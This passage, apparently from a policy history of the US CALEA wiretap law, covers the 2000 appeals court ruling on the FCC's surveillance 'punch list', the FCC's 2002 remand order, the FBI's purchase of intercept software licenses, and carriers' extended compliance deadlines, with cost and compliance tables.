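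The court ruled in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* on August 15, 2000. Writing for a three-judge panel, Tatel (2000) rejected the argument that call-identifying information can only mean telephone numbers. Congress had used "telephone number" elsewhere in CALEA when it meant that, and it had included "signaling" as well as "dialing" information in the definition. The Act's bar on tracking callers with a pen register order would also have been pointless if the definition covered only numbers. But Tatel found that the Act did not clearly require the four punch-list items either, so the FCC could choose between reasonable readings if it explained its choice.

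The FCC had called a new caller's waiting tone an "origin" and had described putting someone on hold and bringing them back as a "temporary origin." It never explained how CALEA's wording could cover such different events. It also had not identified anything wrong with the J-Standard's definitions before departing from them. Judge Tatel considered this especially serious because Congress had given the industry the first chance to write the standard and allowed the FCC to change it only if it was deficient.

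The court was equally critical of how the FCC had handled cost. The FCC had received estimates of up to $4 billion for the core J-Standard, but it relied on the five manufacturers' forecast of $916 million in revenue from that standard, while admitting that the forecast did not include all of the carriers' costs. It then compared the cost of each punch-list item with the cost of the J-Standard and concluded that none was "so exorbitant" that the FCC had to exclude it. Together, the six items added more than 45 percent to the cost of the standard. At the hearing, the judges asked whether 90 percent would have been too much, and the FCC's lawyer supposed that it was "a line-drawing exercise." The FCC had not compared the punch list with other ways of getting the same information, or estimated how the list would affect household telephone bills.

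Tatel's privacy objection concerned only the dialed digits. Callers key in bank account numbers, voice mail passwords, prescription numbers and whole messages for pagers. The government argued that a pen register order entitled it to all of these digits as long as it used reasonably available technology to avoid processing the ones that were content. No court had yet ruled on that argument, and the police might need a full wiretap order.

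Several commenters had suggested ways to give the police the telephone numbers without the rest. The FCC had rejected these suggestions because they would take time, shift costs to the police and make surveillance less efficient. Tatel replied that any privacy protection burdens the police to some extent. The FCC's lawyer had told the judges that the agency dealt with privacy by "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying," but they did not accept this in place of an explanation.

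The ruling left the FCC free to adopt the four items again if it gave better reasons, because the court did not hold that CALEA excludes them.

### What the court left standing

The court upheld the requirement to report tower locations, for which the FCC had given reasons. A mobile phone signals the nearest tower at the start and end of a call, so the tower's location fits the phrase "signaling information." The location also gives the police roughly what they used to learn from a landline number, which usually corresponds to an address. The Justice Department conceded that a pen register order alone was not enough to obtain tower locations. The FCC had also refused a New York Police Department proposal to track phones throughout a call by comparing signals from several towers, because this could undermine privacy.

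The court also upheld the packet-data requirement. A data packet has an address in its header and carries part of a message. The carriers said they could not separate the two, so any packet they delivered under a pen register order would include some content. The FBI said police equipment could separate them and record only the addresses. The FCC found that it did not know enough to decide, so it let carriers deliver whole packets for the time being and asked the Telecommunications Industry Association to propose a better solution within a year. Tatel accepted this approach because it did not require carriers to hand over content without proper legal authority.

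The court also treated these items differently from the punch list because the industry had put both in the standard itself, so the FCC's poor cost analysis did not affect them. This made it hard for outsiders to undo a concession the industry had made to the FBI. The carriers had agreed to report their customers' locations, so when the Center for Democracy and Technology objected, it had to show that the FCC was wrong to leave the standard unchanged.

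### The FCC's second attempt

The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002), released on April 11, restored all four items. Most of the companies and groups that commented had urged the FCC to keep the J-Standard's definitions, but it refused to decide the matter "by head count." It argued that the J-Standard wrongly equated a caller with the caller's telephone number. In the FCC's view, an origin is a person or place, and a telephone number is only one way to identify it.

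The FCC used the J-Standard's own diagrams to justify redefining a termination as "a party or place at the end of a communication path." One diagram shows a suspect talking to one caller while another waits on hold. The waiting caller's connection ends at the suspect's switch, which is not a party to the call and has no telephone number. Under the new definition, a message that someone has gone on hold shows that the connection now ends at the switch, and a busy tone shows that the call ended at the equipment that generates the tone. This explanation was much better than the one the court had rejected, though it still stretched the ordinary meaning of "termination."

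The FCC's answer on cost was less convincing. It interpreted "cost-effective" to mean cheaper than other ways of doing the same thing, then rejected every alternative on other grounds and concluded it had nothing to compare. Instead, it relied on measures that would reduce carriers' costs, especially the FBI's purchases of software from the main manufacturers. It calculated that even if carriers passed on to customers everything the manufacturers hoped to earn from the four items, the one-time cost would average about $1.20 per household with a landline and $1.45 per mobile subscriber.

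BellSouth had said that the six items would cost it between $193 million and $286 million, about half or more of what the manufacturers expected to earn nationwide. The Justice Department called BellSouth's estimate unsubstantiated. The FCC found it unclear how much of the cost would remain after the government's help.

By April 2001, four manufacturers had already included all six items in their software for six major switches, although the legal status of four of the items was still undecided. The cellular industry's association had warned that the FBI's purchases might lead carriers to adopt features before anyone had settled whether they were lawful. The FCC treated the finished software as evidence that restoring the items would cost little, which was true only because the manufacturers had not waited for the legal outcome.

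### The dispute over dialed digits in 2002

Carriers argued again that digits dialed after a call connects are just content to the company carrying the call. The FCC replied that the Act does not specify who has to use the information. A local carrier uses only the area code to route an ordinary long-distance call, and nobody thought it could withhold the other seven digits for that reason. Mobile carriers faced a greater practical problem because they do not normally use tone decoders to set up calls and would have to install them.

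Commenters offered three ways to avoid this. One was for the police to serve a pen register order on the long-distance company, which does use the digits. The FCC objected that a suspect could route a call through several companies, and the police would need an order for each one before they could identify the next. By then the call might be over. Another was for the police to get a full wiretap order. The FCC would not treat this as an alternative because that would mean deciding that a pen register order was insufficient, a question it wanted to leave to the courts.

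AT&T suggested that the police decode the tones themselves, citing an FBI estimate that this could cost them up to $20 million a year. At that rate, the total would have passed the manufacturers' $121 million in a little over six years, and the $121 million did not include all of the carriers' equipment. The two costs were close enough to be worth comparing, but the FCC did not compare them because it had already rejected AT&T's idea on privacy grounds. The police would have had to receive the whole conversation to pick out the digits, while a carrier could send the digits alone. This objection was reasonable, although by the Justice Department's own account traditional pen registers had worked the same way, with the line to the police carrying the sound of the call and their equipment stripping it out.

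The FCC's main concession to privacy was to require that carriers be able to turn dialed digit extraction on and off separately from the other features. A carrier that doubted whether a pen register order was sufficient could then decline to provide the digits, and the police would have to persuade a court. The FCC required carriers to have the capability but did not decide whether a pen register order was enough to use it.

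The off switch gave carriers a practical way to protect their customers, but it did not solve the problem the court had described. When the switch was on, police still received bank account numbers along with telephone numbers. The privacy of those digits now depended on whether each carrier was willing to object and on what each judge decided.

### The packet-data standard

The same argument started again as calls and messages moved onto data networks. In October 2001 a committee of the Telecommunications Industry Association began work on J-STD-025B, an intercept standard for wireless data services. That month the FBI issued a document describing its general needs for data networks. It issued another on internet calling in January 2003 and a third on access to public internet networks that September.

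The FBI took part in drafting J-STD-025B until it withdrew in February 2003. FBI officials told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that their opinion counted as only one vote and that the committee had rejected their contributions several times. The FBI considered the finished standard deficient, but some carriers upgraded their systems to meet it because it was the only official standard for packet data. Under section 107, carriers that follow an industry standard are considered compliant with CALEA unless the FCC changes the standard, so the FBI's objections gave them little reason to wait.

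The FBI could petition the FCC for a remedy, as it had in 1998. In March 2006 the FBI was still considering a petition, both for J-STD-025B and for other data services that had no standard it found acceptable. The FCC (2004) had asked whether the packet standards were deficient and should no longer serve as safe harbors. Two years later it decided that intervening in the standards for broadband and internet telephony would be premature unless someone filed a petition.

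The FBI did better with CableLabs, the cable companies' research body, than in the wireless committee, where it could only argue and vote. CableLabs accepted the FBI's requests and could refuse to certify products that did not meet them.

### Who caused the delay

The Inspector General's auditors blamed CALEA's delays mainly on the standards process and the litigation, while the carriers and the FBI blamed each other.

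Carrier officials said the FBI was slow to define its needs, which delayed products because manufacturers needed a long time to develop a solution. The officials also complained that the FBI opposed any standard that lacked a feature it wanted, when it could have secured the basic features first and added others later. Engineers often did not understand why investigators needed a particular feature, so they saw the requests as overreaching. One official thought the standards committees were too technical for the police to contribute usefully.

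The FBI answered that the committees knew what law enforcement needed and that its requirements changed only when companies introduced new services. Location, for example, was irrelevant to a landline tap but essential for a mobile phone. It said the many meetings over the years had mostly been contentious. It saw the main problem as CALEA letting the telephone industry decide what law enforcement needed. It wanted companies to have to explain why a feature was not feasible, instead of the police having to explain why they wanted it.

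The carriers' complaint about late requirements fits data services better than telephone calls. For telephone calls, the FBI had published its list eighteen months before the J-Standard, and the committee knew what it was leaving out. For data networks, the FBI issued its first general statement only when the industry was starting to write its standard, and its more detailed requirements came later. The complaint that the FBI asked for everything at once is fair for the punch list, which included three items the Act did not require.

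Neither side said much about the FCC, which accounts for most of the time after 1997. The court had the case for about 12 of the roughly 49 months between the Justice Department's petition and the final order, and the FCC had it for the other 37. After the court's ruling, the FCC finished collecting comments in December 2000, then took 16 months to issue its decision. The FCC's weak reasoning in 1999 had also made this second round necessary.

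### Was it a good way to write a standard?

The J-Standard, the industry's first attempt, worked better than the later arguments suggest. It gave the police much of what they had asked for, including cell tower locations, and no one disputed its core. Engineers who knew the equipment had also worked out details that neither Congress nor the FBI could have supplied.

The right to petition was also useful, because without it the FBI could not have added the six items it won, and privacy groups could not have challenged the ones they opposed. But the court case produced only modest changes. The FCC reinstated all four items 31 months after first adopting them, with better definitions and an off switch for one of them.

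The FBI's proposal to make companies prove that a feature was not feasible would probably have been faster, but it would also have removed most of the limits that Congress wrote into the Act. The FCC rejected the surveillance status message because the Act did not require it, not because it was difficult to build. Extracting dialed digits was also feasible, and under a test of feasibility alone, the FCC would have had no reason to consider that those digits can include bank account numbers.

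A simpler remedy would have been to add deadlines. Congress gave carriers four years to comply but set no deadline for the standard that compliance depended on. It could still have let the industry write the first version, while setting one deadline for publishing it and another for the FCC to rule on any petition. The uncontested parts could have taken effect in the meantime.

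## Paying for the feature

Congress used installation dates to decide who would pay to add the standard's wiretap features to thousands of switches. The government would pay to upgrade equipment that carriers had installed by January 1, 1995, about ten weeks after CALEA became law, and carriers would pay for anything later. The government spent most of its money on software that many landline carriers then left switched off.

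### The cutoff date

Under section 109 of the Act, the Attorney General may agree to pay "all reasonable costs directly associated" with adapting the older equipment. If a carrier asks for payment and the Attorney General does not agree, the equipment is deemed compliant even though it cannot do what the Act requires. That status lasts until the carrier replaces the equipment, significantly upgrades it or makes some other major modification. Until then, a court cannot order the carrier to adapt it.

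Suppose the shop's telephone company installed its switch in 1992. The company asks the FBI to pay for adding intercept software, and the FBI declines. If police with a wiretap order then cannot isolate the shop's forwarded calls because of the switch, the company has not broken the law. If the company buys a new switch in 1999, it must pay to make the new one comply.

This rule spared carriers from paying to rebuild equipment they had bought before the law existed. It also made the FBI decide whether each upgrade was worth the money. But it gave carriers no reason to hurry or to ask for a low price, because an unmodified switch cost them nothing. The FBI's 1997 reimbursement rule, *Implementation of Section 109 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, confirmed that carriers did not have to spend anything on eligible equipment before signing an agreement.

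Mobile carriers complained that their networks changed so fast that the cutoff date effectively excluded them from reimbursement. The FBI replied that it could not change a date set by Congress. Later figures support the carriers' complaint. In *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General listed 11,742 landline switches from before the cutoff and 2,935 from after it, compared with 317 and 1,799 mobile switches. The government was therefore financially responsible for about 80 percent of landline switches but only 15 percent of mobile ones. Yet by 2006, almost 90 percent of intercepts were on mobile systems.

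The words "significantly upgraded" caused more trouble. Manufacturers regularly issue new software for their switches. If every release counted as a significant upgrade, the government would soon owe almost nothing, and if none did, a carrier could keep an exempt switch for decades. Half of the 16 industry representatives who commented on the FBI's draft rule asked for a definition. The FBI postponed defining the term so it could start paying carriers whose switches had not changed, and was still consulting on a definition in October 2001. Industry groups sued in April 1998 over another phrase, "installed or deployed," and lost in August 2000.

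### How the money arrived

Section 110 authorized $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998. An authorization only lets Congress provide money later, and Congress appropriated nothing for the first two years. In September 1996 it created the Telecommunications Carrier Compliance Fund and put in $60 million. The Justice Department added $40 million from another account, and the customs and postal inspection services together gave about $2.6 million. The fund received nothing more until fiscal 2000.

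By the end of fiscal 2001, deposits had reached $499,557,146, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. About four-fifths of that, $397 million, arrived after the original compliance deadline of October 1998. In 1994 carriers had feared that the money would run out while they still had duties to meet, but for several years the problem was that most of it had not arrived.

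Congress also wanted to see a plan before the FBI spent anything. The plan had to rank the older equipment by investigative need and estimate the yearly cost of adapting it. Congress could block the spending by passing a law.

The FBI's 1997 rule set out how a carrier would be reimbursed. The FBI would choose carriers according to past surveillance, the services they offered and the age of their equipment. Each carrier would submit a cost estimate, negotiate an agreement, do the work and then claim payment. If asked, the carrier had to prove that a cost was reasonable and directly tied to CALEA. At a small company where the chief executive was also the network engineer, the government would pay for the hours that person spent fitting the intercept feature into the network, but not for the hours spent running the business. If a modification had other uses, the government would pay only the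 extra cost of making it suitable for the police.

Paying carriers their actual costs protects the government from claims for unrelated work, but a carrier that finds a cheaper method just receives a smaller payment. The government also has to negotiate separately with every carrier.

### Buying the software for everyone

The FBI therefore decided to buy the software from the manufacturers. It paid for right-to-use licenses, which let any carrier that owned a manufacturer's switches install the intercept software free. The 1996 law that created the fund allowed payments to manufacturers as well as carriers.

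Writing intercept software for a switch model costs about the same whether one carrier uses it or a hundred do, so a single national buyer could expect a large discount. The FBI's general counsel also argued that the national purchase made it less likely that manufacturers would make large profits on sales to carriers, which would pass the bill to the government.

The carriers' proposals gave the FBI another reason to avoid separate deals. The FBI showed the auditors estimates from GTE, SBC and Verizon that together exceeded the entire $500 million. It considered them exorbitant, though SBC and Verizon had submitted theirs after the license agreements already reduced their costs.

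Between February 1998 and April 2003, the FBI spent about $400 million on licenses from manufacturers including Nortel, Lucent, Motorola, Siemens and AG Communications. It spent another $50 million on dial-out software, which removes the need for a reserved line to the police. Siemens received $19.8 million for that software, Lucent $19.6 million and Nortel $10.7 million.

The licenses covered equipment from before and after the cutoff date, so the government also bought software that the Act had expected carriers to buy themselves. This probably helped mobile carriers most, since most of their switches were new.

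It is unclear whether the FBI got a good price. Auditors offered no opinion in 2004, 2006 or 2008, because the manufacturers would not give the FBI adequate cost data. Five manufacturers had likewise asked the FCC (1999) to keep data they had submitted to it confidential. Without an audit opinion, the FBI justified the prices in its own written findings. It had negotiated prices well below the manufacturers' first offers, but the manufacturers chose those offers, so the discount is weak evidence that the final prices were good.

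Manufacturers had told the FCC they expected to earn $916 million from the core J-Standard. The FBI's $400 million was less than half of that, which suggests a real discount. The comparison is rough because the two figures do not cover exactly the same companies or products, and the $916 million was the manufacturers' own forecast.

A license let a carrier use the software, but the carrier still had to install it, turn on the intercept features, train its staff and control who could use those features. The agreements did not pay for that work or guarantee that it would happen. The manufacturers earned their money by supplying the software, whether or not anyone could use it for a wiretap. The FBI estimated that carriers had activated it on only 10 to 20 percent of landline switches.

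### The price of switching it on

From mid-2003, the FBI negotiated with four large regional telephone companies over the cost of activating the software on their older switches. The companies were Verizon, BellSouth, Qwest and SBC, according to *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI's finance staff reviewed Verizon's revised estimate line by line.

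| Item | Verizon's estimate | FBI's figure | Reason for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, support and maintenance | $1,358,566 | $680,147 | Some testing was of switches outside the program, and Verizon could recover other costs through its wiretap fees |
| Security system and training | $898,290 | $898,290 | |
| Memory for dial-out | $733,170 | $733,170 | |
| Activating the switches | $531,976 | $531,976 | |
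| Receiver and sender cards | $351,710 | $0 | The FBI classed them as capacity costs |
| Outside contractor | $288,456 | $0 | The FBI considered this outside the scope of CALEA |
| Internal policies and planning | $87,424 | $87,424 | |
| **Total** | **$4,249,592** | **$2,931,007** | |

The FBI's total was about $2,530 per switch for 1,158 switches. Activation accounted for only about $460 of that, and most of the rest paid for testing, security and memory. The final contract, signed in November 2005, covered 1,140 switches at $2,550 each. BellSouth accepted about $1.6 million for 667 switches, or $2,410 each.

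Under its contract, Verizon received a fixed price for each switch after certifying that it had completed the upgrade. This gave it a reason to finish the work and keep its costs down, which neither the licenses nor the deemed-compliant rule did. But the payment depended on Verizon's own certification. The FBI did not test the switches under either agreement, and the auditors confirmed the work by asking the carriers. The auditors also could not determine how often the police had used the switches, because the carriers did not track intercepts by switch.

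Activation was cheap compared with the licenses. The landline carriers in the auditors' 2006 sample had 4,135 older switches, of which 1,624 were compliant. Activating the other 2,511 at about $2,500 each would have cost about $6.3 million, or 1.4 percent of what the FBI had spent on licenses. Several of the carriers said they were waiting for FBI reimbursement before starting or finishing the work.

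Two settlements with large companies do not prove that every switch could have been activated for $2,500. Staff turnover at a third company delayed its negotiations. The fourth asked for $170 million, enough to activate 68,000 switches at $2,500 each, several times the number in the country. The FBI called the request completely unjustified and stopped negotiating.

Urgent work could also cost far more. Before the 2002 Winter Olympics, the FBI paid Qwest $2.2 million to develop and install intercept capabilities around Salt Lake City. The agreement covered 29 switches, at about $76,000 each, though it also included planning a network to deliver intercepts to the police.

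Qwest and SBC eventually activated the software on their networks without reimbursement, according to the FBI. One of them must have been the company that asked for $170 million, since Verizon and BellSouth had settled. The auditors do not explain why the two companies went ahead. The companies may have upgraded switches and lost the exemption, or decided that the work was not worth arguing over. Either way, the government's refusal to pay did not leave those networks permanently unable to carry out wiretaps.

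In 2006, the auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending more on landline switches, because so many intercepts had moved to mobile phones. Congress took back $40.3 million from the fund in 2007, which ended plans for further agreements. By December 2007, the FBI had spent $451.7 million on licenses and $7.5 million on deployment, activation and testing, and $5,037 remained.

The money Congress took back might have covered much of the cost of activating the wiretap feature on older landline switches. At $2,500 each, activating all 11,742 counted in 2004 would have cost about $29 million. That is a minimum, since about 60 percent did not yet have the software installed, and some might have needed other upgrades first.

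### Estimates for newer equipment

In 1999, before most of the licenses were in place, carriers gave the FCC estimates of their compliance costs. GTE expected to spend more than $400 million on its landline network for the core J-Standard. SBC expected to spend $326 million on its landline network and $37.2 million on its mobile one. AT&T put the cost at almost $500,000 a switch.

These estimates included much more than activation. SBC counted software, engineering, installation, extra hardware and the cost of making general upgrades earlier than planned. By the time the price was about $2,500 a switch, the FBI had already paid for the software, so that later price does not show that the carriers had exaggerated.

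The Justice Department and the FBI argued that the manufacturers' figures were too high because they used list prices, although carriers often received discounts of up to 65 percent. A 65 percent discount would have reduced the $916 million figure for the core standard to about $321 million. The United States Telephone Association replied that nobody had shown that such discounts were available for intercept software.

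Most estimates covered whole networks and did not separate old equipment from new. The best indication of the cost for newer equipment is probably the Personal Communications Industry Association's $639 million estimate for mobile carriers, because 85 percent of the mobile switches counted in 2004 dated from after the cutoff. But that estimate was based on AT&T's cost per switch, which was higher than other carriers' estimates.

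### When compliance is not reasonably achievable

A carrier that cannot afford to adapt newer equipment can petition the FCC, which has a year to decide whether compliance would impose "significant difficulty or expense" on the carrier or its customers. Section 109 lists eleven factors for the FCC to consider. In July 2006, the FCC explained in the Federal Register what it expected a petitioner to show for each.

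| Factor in the Act | What the FCC expected in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Public safety and national security | Evidence including the number of surveillance requests in the past five years |
| Basic residential telephone rates | Relevant only to certain regulated residential telephone companies |
| Privacy and security of communications the police may not intercept | Proof that the available solutions could not protect them |
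| Cost-effective methods | Proof that every identified solution would cause significant difficulty or expense |
| Nature and cost of the equipment or service | Proof of harm to the carrier's facilities, as well as cost |
| Operation of the equipment or service | Proof of a specific harm to operations |
| Encouraging new technology | Proof that CALEA was blocking a particular service or would force one off the market |
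| The carrier's finances | Balance sheets and an analysis of available loans, investment and public aid |
| Competition | Proof of a specific, measurable harm |
| Design work begun before 1995 | Unlikely to apply to broadband or internet calling |
| Anything else the FCC considers appropriate | Judged case by case, but the lack of a standard or product was not enough |

The FCC had been more encouraging in its first guidance, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999). It gave no factor special weight, and it did not expect carriers to replace costly equipment or change suppliers just to comply. It would count only the costs that CALEA added. By 2006 it was giving more weight to public safety and national security, and a petition that overlooked a solution the FCC knew about would probably fail.

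Each petition cost $5,200 to file, and the FCC refused to let small carriers share one because their equipment and finances differed. A carrier also had to compare alternatives, for example by weighing years of payments to a trusted third party against the cost of buying its own equipment. Even if a petition succeeded, the Justice Department could choose not to pay, and if it did pay, it had to cover only the cheapest solution.

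This approach discouraged carriers from using the petition to avoid an ordinary expense. It was less useful to a small company that could afford neither the feature nor the evidence needed to support a petition. The FCC said it would consider a carrier's resources and might let a small rural carrier analyze just one genuine solution.

### Why the FCC refused a surcharge

Carriers that did not qualify for relief could absorb the cost or try to recover it from customers. Mobile companies could raise their prices as far as competition allowed, while telephone companies with regulated rates needed permission to raise theirs. Some commenters asked for a national surcharge or a shared fund, which would have spread the cost over more customers and helped companies with few subscribers.

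The FCC refused to adopt a surcharge in 2006 because it thought one would create more paperwork and give carriers "little incentive" to minimize their costs. If the surcharge money had been pooled, a carrier that chose an expensive solution could have passed much of the bill to other companies' customers. Without a pool, each carrier had a reason to look for a cheaper product, but small carriers still had to spread the fixed costs over fewer customers.

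The FCC also barred carriers from recovering the cost of building the capability through the fees they charged police for wiretaps. They could charge only for carrying out each intercept. In 2002 the FCC had said such recovery would help soften the cost of the punch list, but it now said that had been a mistake. It agreed with the Justice Department that such charges would be an "end-run" around the limits in section 109.

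The decision is consistent with the Act, but it weakened the restraint that Jerry Berman of the EFF had hoped to get by making the government pay. The FBI could ask for a feature in newer equipment without paying to build it, so only the standards process and the FCC's review of costs limited its requests.

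## Setting deadlines, enforcing them and counting who complied

Congress gave carriers four years to comply with CALEA, until October 25, 1998. Extensions moved that date to June 2000, June 2002, June 2004 and then June 2006, almost twelve years after the Act. By March 2006 the FBI had not taken any carrier to court for missing a deadline, and neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many carriers had met one.

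### The first postponement

Section 107 allows extensions of up to two years each, and a carrier may ask for more than one. The FCC must consult the Attorney General before granting an extension.

On March 30, 1998, AT&T Wireless, Lucent and Ericsson asked the FCC for two more years to comply because the hardware and software would not be ready. Many other companies also asked for extensions. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the FCC to delay the law indefinitely while the industry wrote a narrower standard, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

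The FBI opposed a general delay, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1998), adopted that September. The FBI pointed out that under the Act, the lack of a settled standard does not excuse a carrier from complying. It also said delay would put the public at risk, and it offered not to sue companies that promised to develop and use compliant equipment.

The FCC agreed that the lack of a standard was no excuse, but said that the industry had a standard and justified the extension on the grounds that it lacked equipment. The dispute over the standard had itself delayed the equipment. Motorola had told one mobile carrier that it had no compliant equipment to sell because of the controversy, and Lucent and Ericsson said that further development would waste resources until somebody settled the dispute.

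The FCC responded to public safety concerns by saying that carriers still had their older duty to help with wiretaps, and that nothing it decided could make the equipment available by October. It rejected the FBI's offer partly because state and local police could still have sued a carrier that had settled with the FBI.

The FCC extended the deadline to June 30, 2000 for every carrier. The FBI had argued that the Act allowed extensions only for individual carriers that asked for them. The FCC replied that every carrier would get the same answer, and that it could not decide potentially thousands of identical petitions before the original deadline. The blanket extension made administrative sense because no carrier could buy a finished product, but it also meant that no carrier had to explain when it would be ready.

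### The flexible deployment program

In January 2000, the FBI offered carriers a plan it called flexible deployment. Carriers would give the FBI a schedule for activating the intercept software on all their switches, along with information about recent surveillance on their networks. In return, the FBI would support their requests to the FCC for more time, as long as the schedule did not delay work in places where police did a lot of wiretapping. Carriers could then install the software during ordinary upgrades, which was cheaper than making a special change.

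The program ran in four rounds, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General listed in 2006.

| Round | Carriers could join | Extension until | Carriers filing | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: landline and mobile | January to June 2000 | June 30, 2002 | 1,400 | 10,784 |
| 2: packet data | August to November 2001 | November 19, 2003 | Canceled | Canceled |
| 3: landline and mobile | May to June 2002 | June 30, 2004 | 607 | 7,317 |
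| 4: landline and mobile | May to June 2004 | June 30, 2006 | 400 | 1,287 |

The FBI canceled the second round because packet data had so few technical standards. The FCC set a separate deadline for the punch list's six extra capabilities, first September 2001 and then, after the court case, June 30, 2002. The third round opened the month after that decision, so carriers could request a two-year extension before the new deadline.

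From September 2001, the FCC treated a carrier as having a preliminary extension of up to two years as soon as it filed a proper request. FBI officials told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, for its April 2004 report, that the FCC had still not ruled on the major carriers' requests from the third round. Those carriers were therefore in their second two-year extension without a decision on whether they qualified.

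The FBI complained that carriers could put off the work by repeatedly requesting extensions, and the auditors agreed that the extensions had delayed the law by nearly four years. But the FBI had proposed the program and supported the early requests. An industry representative told the auditors that a plan involving hundreds of extensions had been "good enough at the time" for the FBI. The FBI changed its position in April 2003, when it refused to support requests from SBC, Verizon and BellSouth. That refusal probably had little effect, because a carrier's preliminary extension began when the carrier filed, with or without the FBI's support.

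The program improved on the blanket extension of 1998 because the FBI learned each participating carrier's plans and could press for work on the busiest switches first. Its weakness was that each carrier proposed its own schedule and lost nothing by asking for a new one two years later.

In May 2006, the FCC's *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* limited section 107 extensions to equipment that a carrier had installed or deployed before October 25, 1998. The FCC called the Act's wording on this point unambiguous, although nearly eight years had passed since the original deadline. The roughly 300 carriers with requests on file had to confirm in writing that their requests covered only this older equipment, or the FCC would dismiss the requests. Carriers asking for more time also had to provide a dated plan and show what they had done to comply since June 2002.

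### What a court could order

Section 108 of CALEA (*Enforcement orders* in the U.S. Code) lets a court order a carrier to comply. Suppose the police have a wiretap order for a shop that forwards its calls, but the shop's telephone company cannot isolate the forwarded calls. The police can go back to the judge who approved the tap, or the Attorney General can sue the company.

The judge can issue the order only after finding that the police have no other reasonable way to get the calls. If the answering service's telephone company could intercept them, the judge cannot issue the order. The judge must also find that the shop's telephone company could reasonably comply using available technology, or could have done so if it had acted in time.

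Three further limits apply even if the police prove both points. The judge cannot require more simultaneous taps than the Attorney General has agreed to pay for. Unless the government has agreed to pay, the judge also cannot overrule an FCC decision that compliance is not reasonably achievable, or make a company modify an exempt older switch.

A judge who issues an order must allow a reasonable time to obey it, taking into account the company's good faith and the effect on its business. The fine of up to $10,000 a day covers only days after the order, or after a later date the judge sets. A carrier that was five years late would owe nothing for those years, and it could avoid any fine by complying once it had lost in court.

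### Why nobody sued

The FBI told the auditors that it had never used section 108 to sue carriers because they did not yet have to comply. It said the payment rule exempted the older switches and extensions covered the newer ones.

An industry representative drew a different conclusion, arguing that in ten years the Justice Department must never have had a case in which it could prove both that a carrier had failed in its duty and that important evidence was being lost as a result. The FBI never produced such a case for the auditors either, which supports this argument. The representative added that the extensions were no obstacle because the FCC had not ruled on the latest requests. This point is weak, since the FCC's notice gave carriers a preliminary extension while they waited.

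State and local police had a more practical explanation. If they knew a carrier could not do a tap, they did not spend time and money getting a court order for it. One local official said a judge would have been willing to call a carrier to account, but the hearing would have taken three months to arrange. By then the wiretap order would normally have expired, and the investigation would probably have moved on. The official's agency usually settled for a traditional wiretap.

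Settling for another method also made a lawsuit harder to win. A judge first had to find that the police had no reasonable alternative, and a carrier could cite each workaround, including the tools the FBI built for itself, as evidence that they had one.

The FBI wanted the FCC to enforce CALEA. It noted that the FCC already used its general powers to make carriers meet other deadlines, such as the one for letting customers keep their phone numbers when they changed companies. Carriers replied that Congress had given that job to the courts alone. In its 2006 order, the FCC sided with the FBI. It found that it could fine companies or order them to stop violating its rules, and it wrote the four capabilities CALEA requires into those rules for every kind of carrier. The courts would normally become involved after a tap had failed, but the FCC could act against an unprepared carrier before the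 police had asked that carrier for anything.

### How many switches were ready

Government reports often measured different stages of the work, such as installing the software or activating it, which makes their figures easy to misread.

The 2004 report found the software installed on 39 percent of older landline switches, 51 percent of newer ones, and 85 percent of both older and newer mobile switches. Installation was more common where police did more surveillance. Among older landline switches, 54 percent in high-priority areas had the software, compared with 28 percent elsewhere.

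The FBI had only estimates of how many switches had the software activated. In 2006, it put the share at 10 to 20 percent for landline networks, about 50 percent for older mobile switches and 90 percent for newer ones, the same percentages it had given in 2004. The 2004 report sometimes describes these as shares of all switches and sometimes as shares of the switches that already had the software. For landline networks, that means roughly 1,500 to 2,900 activated switches if the percentages apply to all switches, but only about 600 to 1,200 if they apply to those that already had the software.

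The auditors also asked five landline carriers for their own numbers.

| Carrier | Older switches | Compliant | Newer switches | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| B | 634 | 634 | 113 | 113 |
| C | Not known | Not known | 270 | 270 |
| D | 1,311 | 989 | 380 | 380 |
| E | 290 | 1 | 222 | 222 |
| **Total** | **4,135** | **1,624 (39%)** | **1,285** | **1,285 (100%)** |

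Carrier C had inherited many of its switches from other companies and thought that some might date from before 1995. Three mobile carriers, which had only newer switches, reported that all 872 of them were compliant.

The carriers behind the 39 percent average made very different decisions. Carrier B had made all its older switches compliant. Carriers A and E had made all their newer switches compliant but had done almost nothing to the older ones that the payment rule exempted.

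The carriers' numbers also cast doubt on the FBI's estimate. These five companies reported 2,909 compliant landline switches, about a fifth of the 14,677 the FBI counted nationwide in 2004. If both those reports and the FBI's highest estimate were right, the other landline carriers had almost no compliant switches. Either the estimate was too low or some carriers were overstating their progress.

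### Why nobody could check

The FBI often inferred compliance from the absence of a filing. It used an industry directory to estimate the total number of telephone switches, and concluded that 80 to 85 percent of landline switches had been part of the flexible deployment program. It assumed that the rest complied because their owners had not asked for extensions. It also assumed that about 1,000 carriers had become compliant between the first and fourth rounds, because 1,400 had filed in the first and only 400 in the fourth.

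The falling counts were not a reliable measure of compliance. The auditors noted that the 400 carriers in the last round were not necessarily among the original 1,400. A carrier might also not have filed because it did not know about the program, or because all its switches were old enough to be exempt. The number of switches in the program fell by 88 percent between the first round and the last. If that drop had reflected compliance, most landline switches would have been active by 2004, but the FBI's own estimate was 20 percent at most.

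The FCC could not supply a better figure because it did not know how many carriers existed. Some carriers told it they could carry out taps but had never received a request. The FCC could not tell whether these carriers were ready or were counting on never being asked. CALEA required carriers to have the capability but not to prove it or report it.

In 2004, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI keep a count of compliant switches. The FBI replied that carriers had no obligation to provide the information, then sent them a voluntary survey in late 2005. The Inspector General published the results in a March 2008 audit. The 258 carriers that answered had 3,858 switches, about 19 percent of the FBI's estimate of the national total.

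| Stage reached | Switches | Share of those reported |
|---|---|---|
| Software installed | 3,689 | 96% |
| Installed and activated | 3,538 | 92% |
| Activated, with staff trained to use it | 2,328 | 60% |

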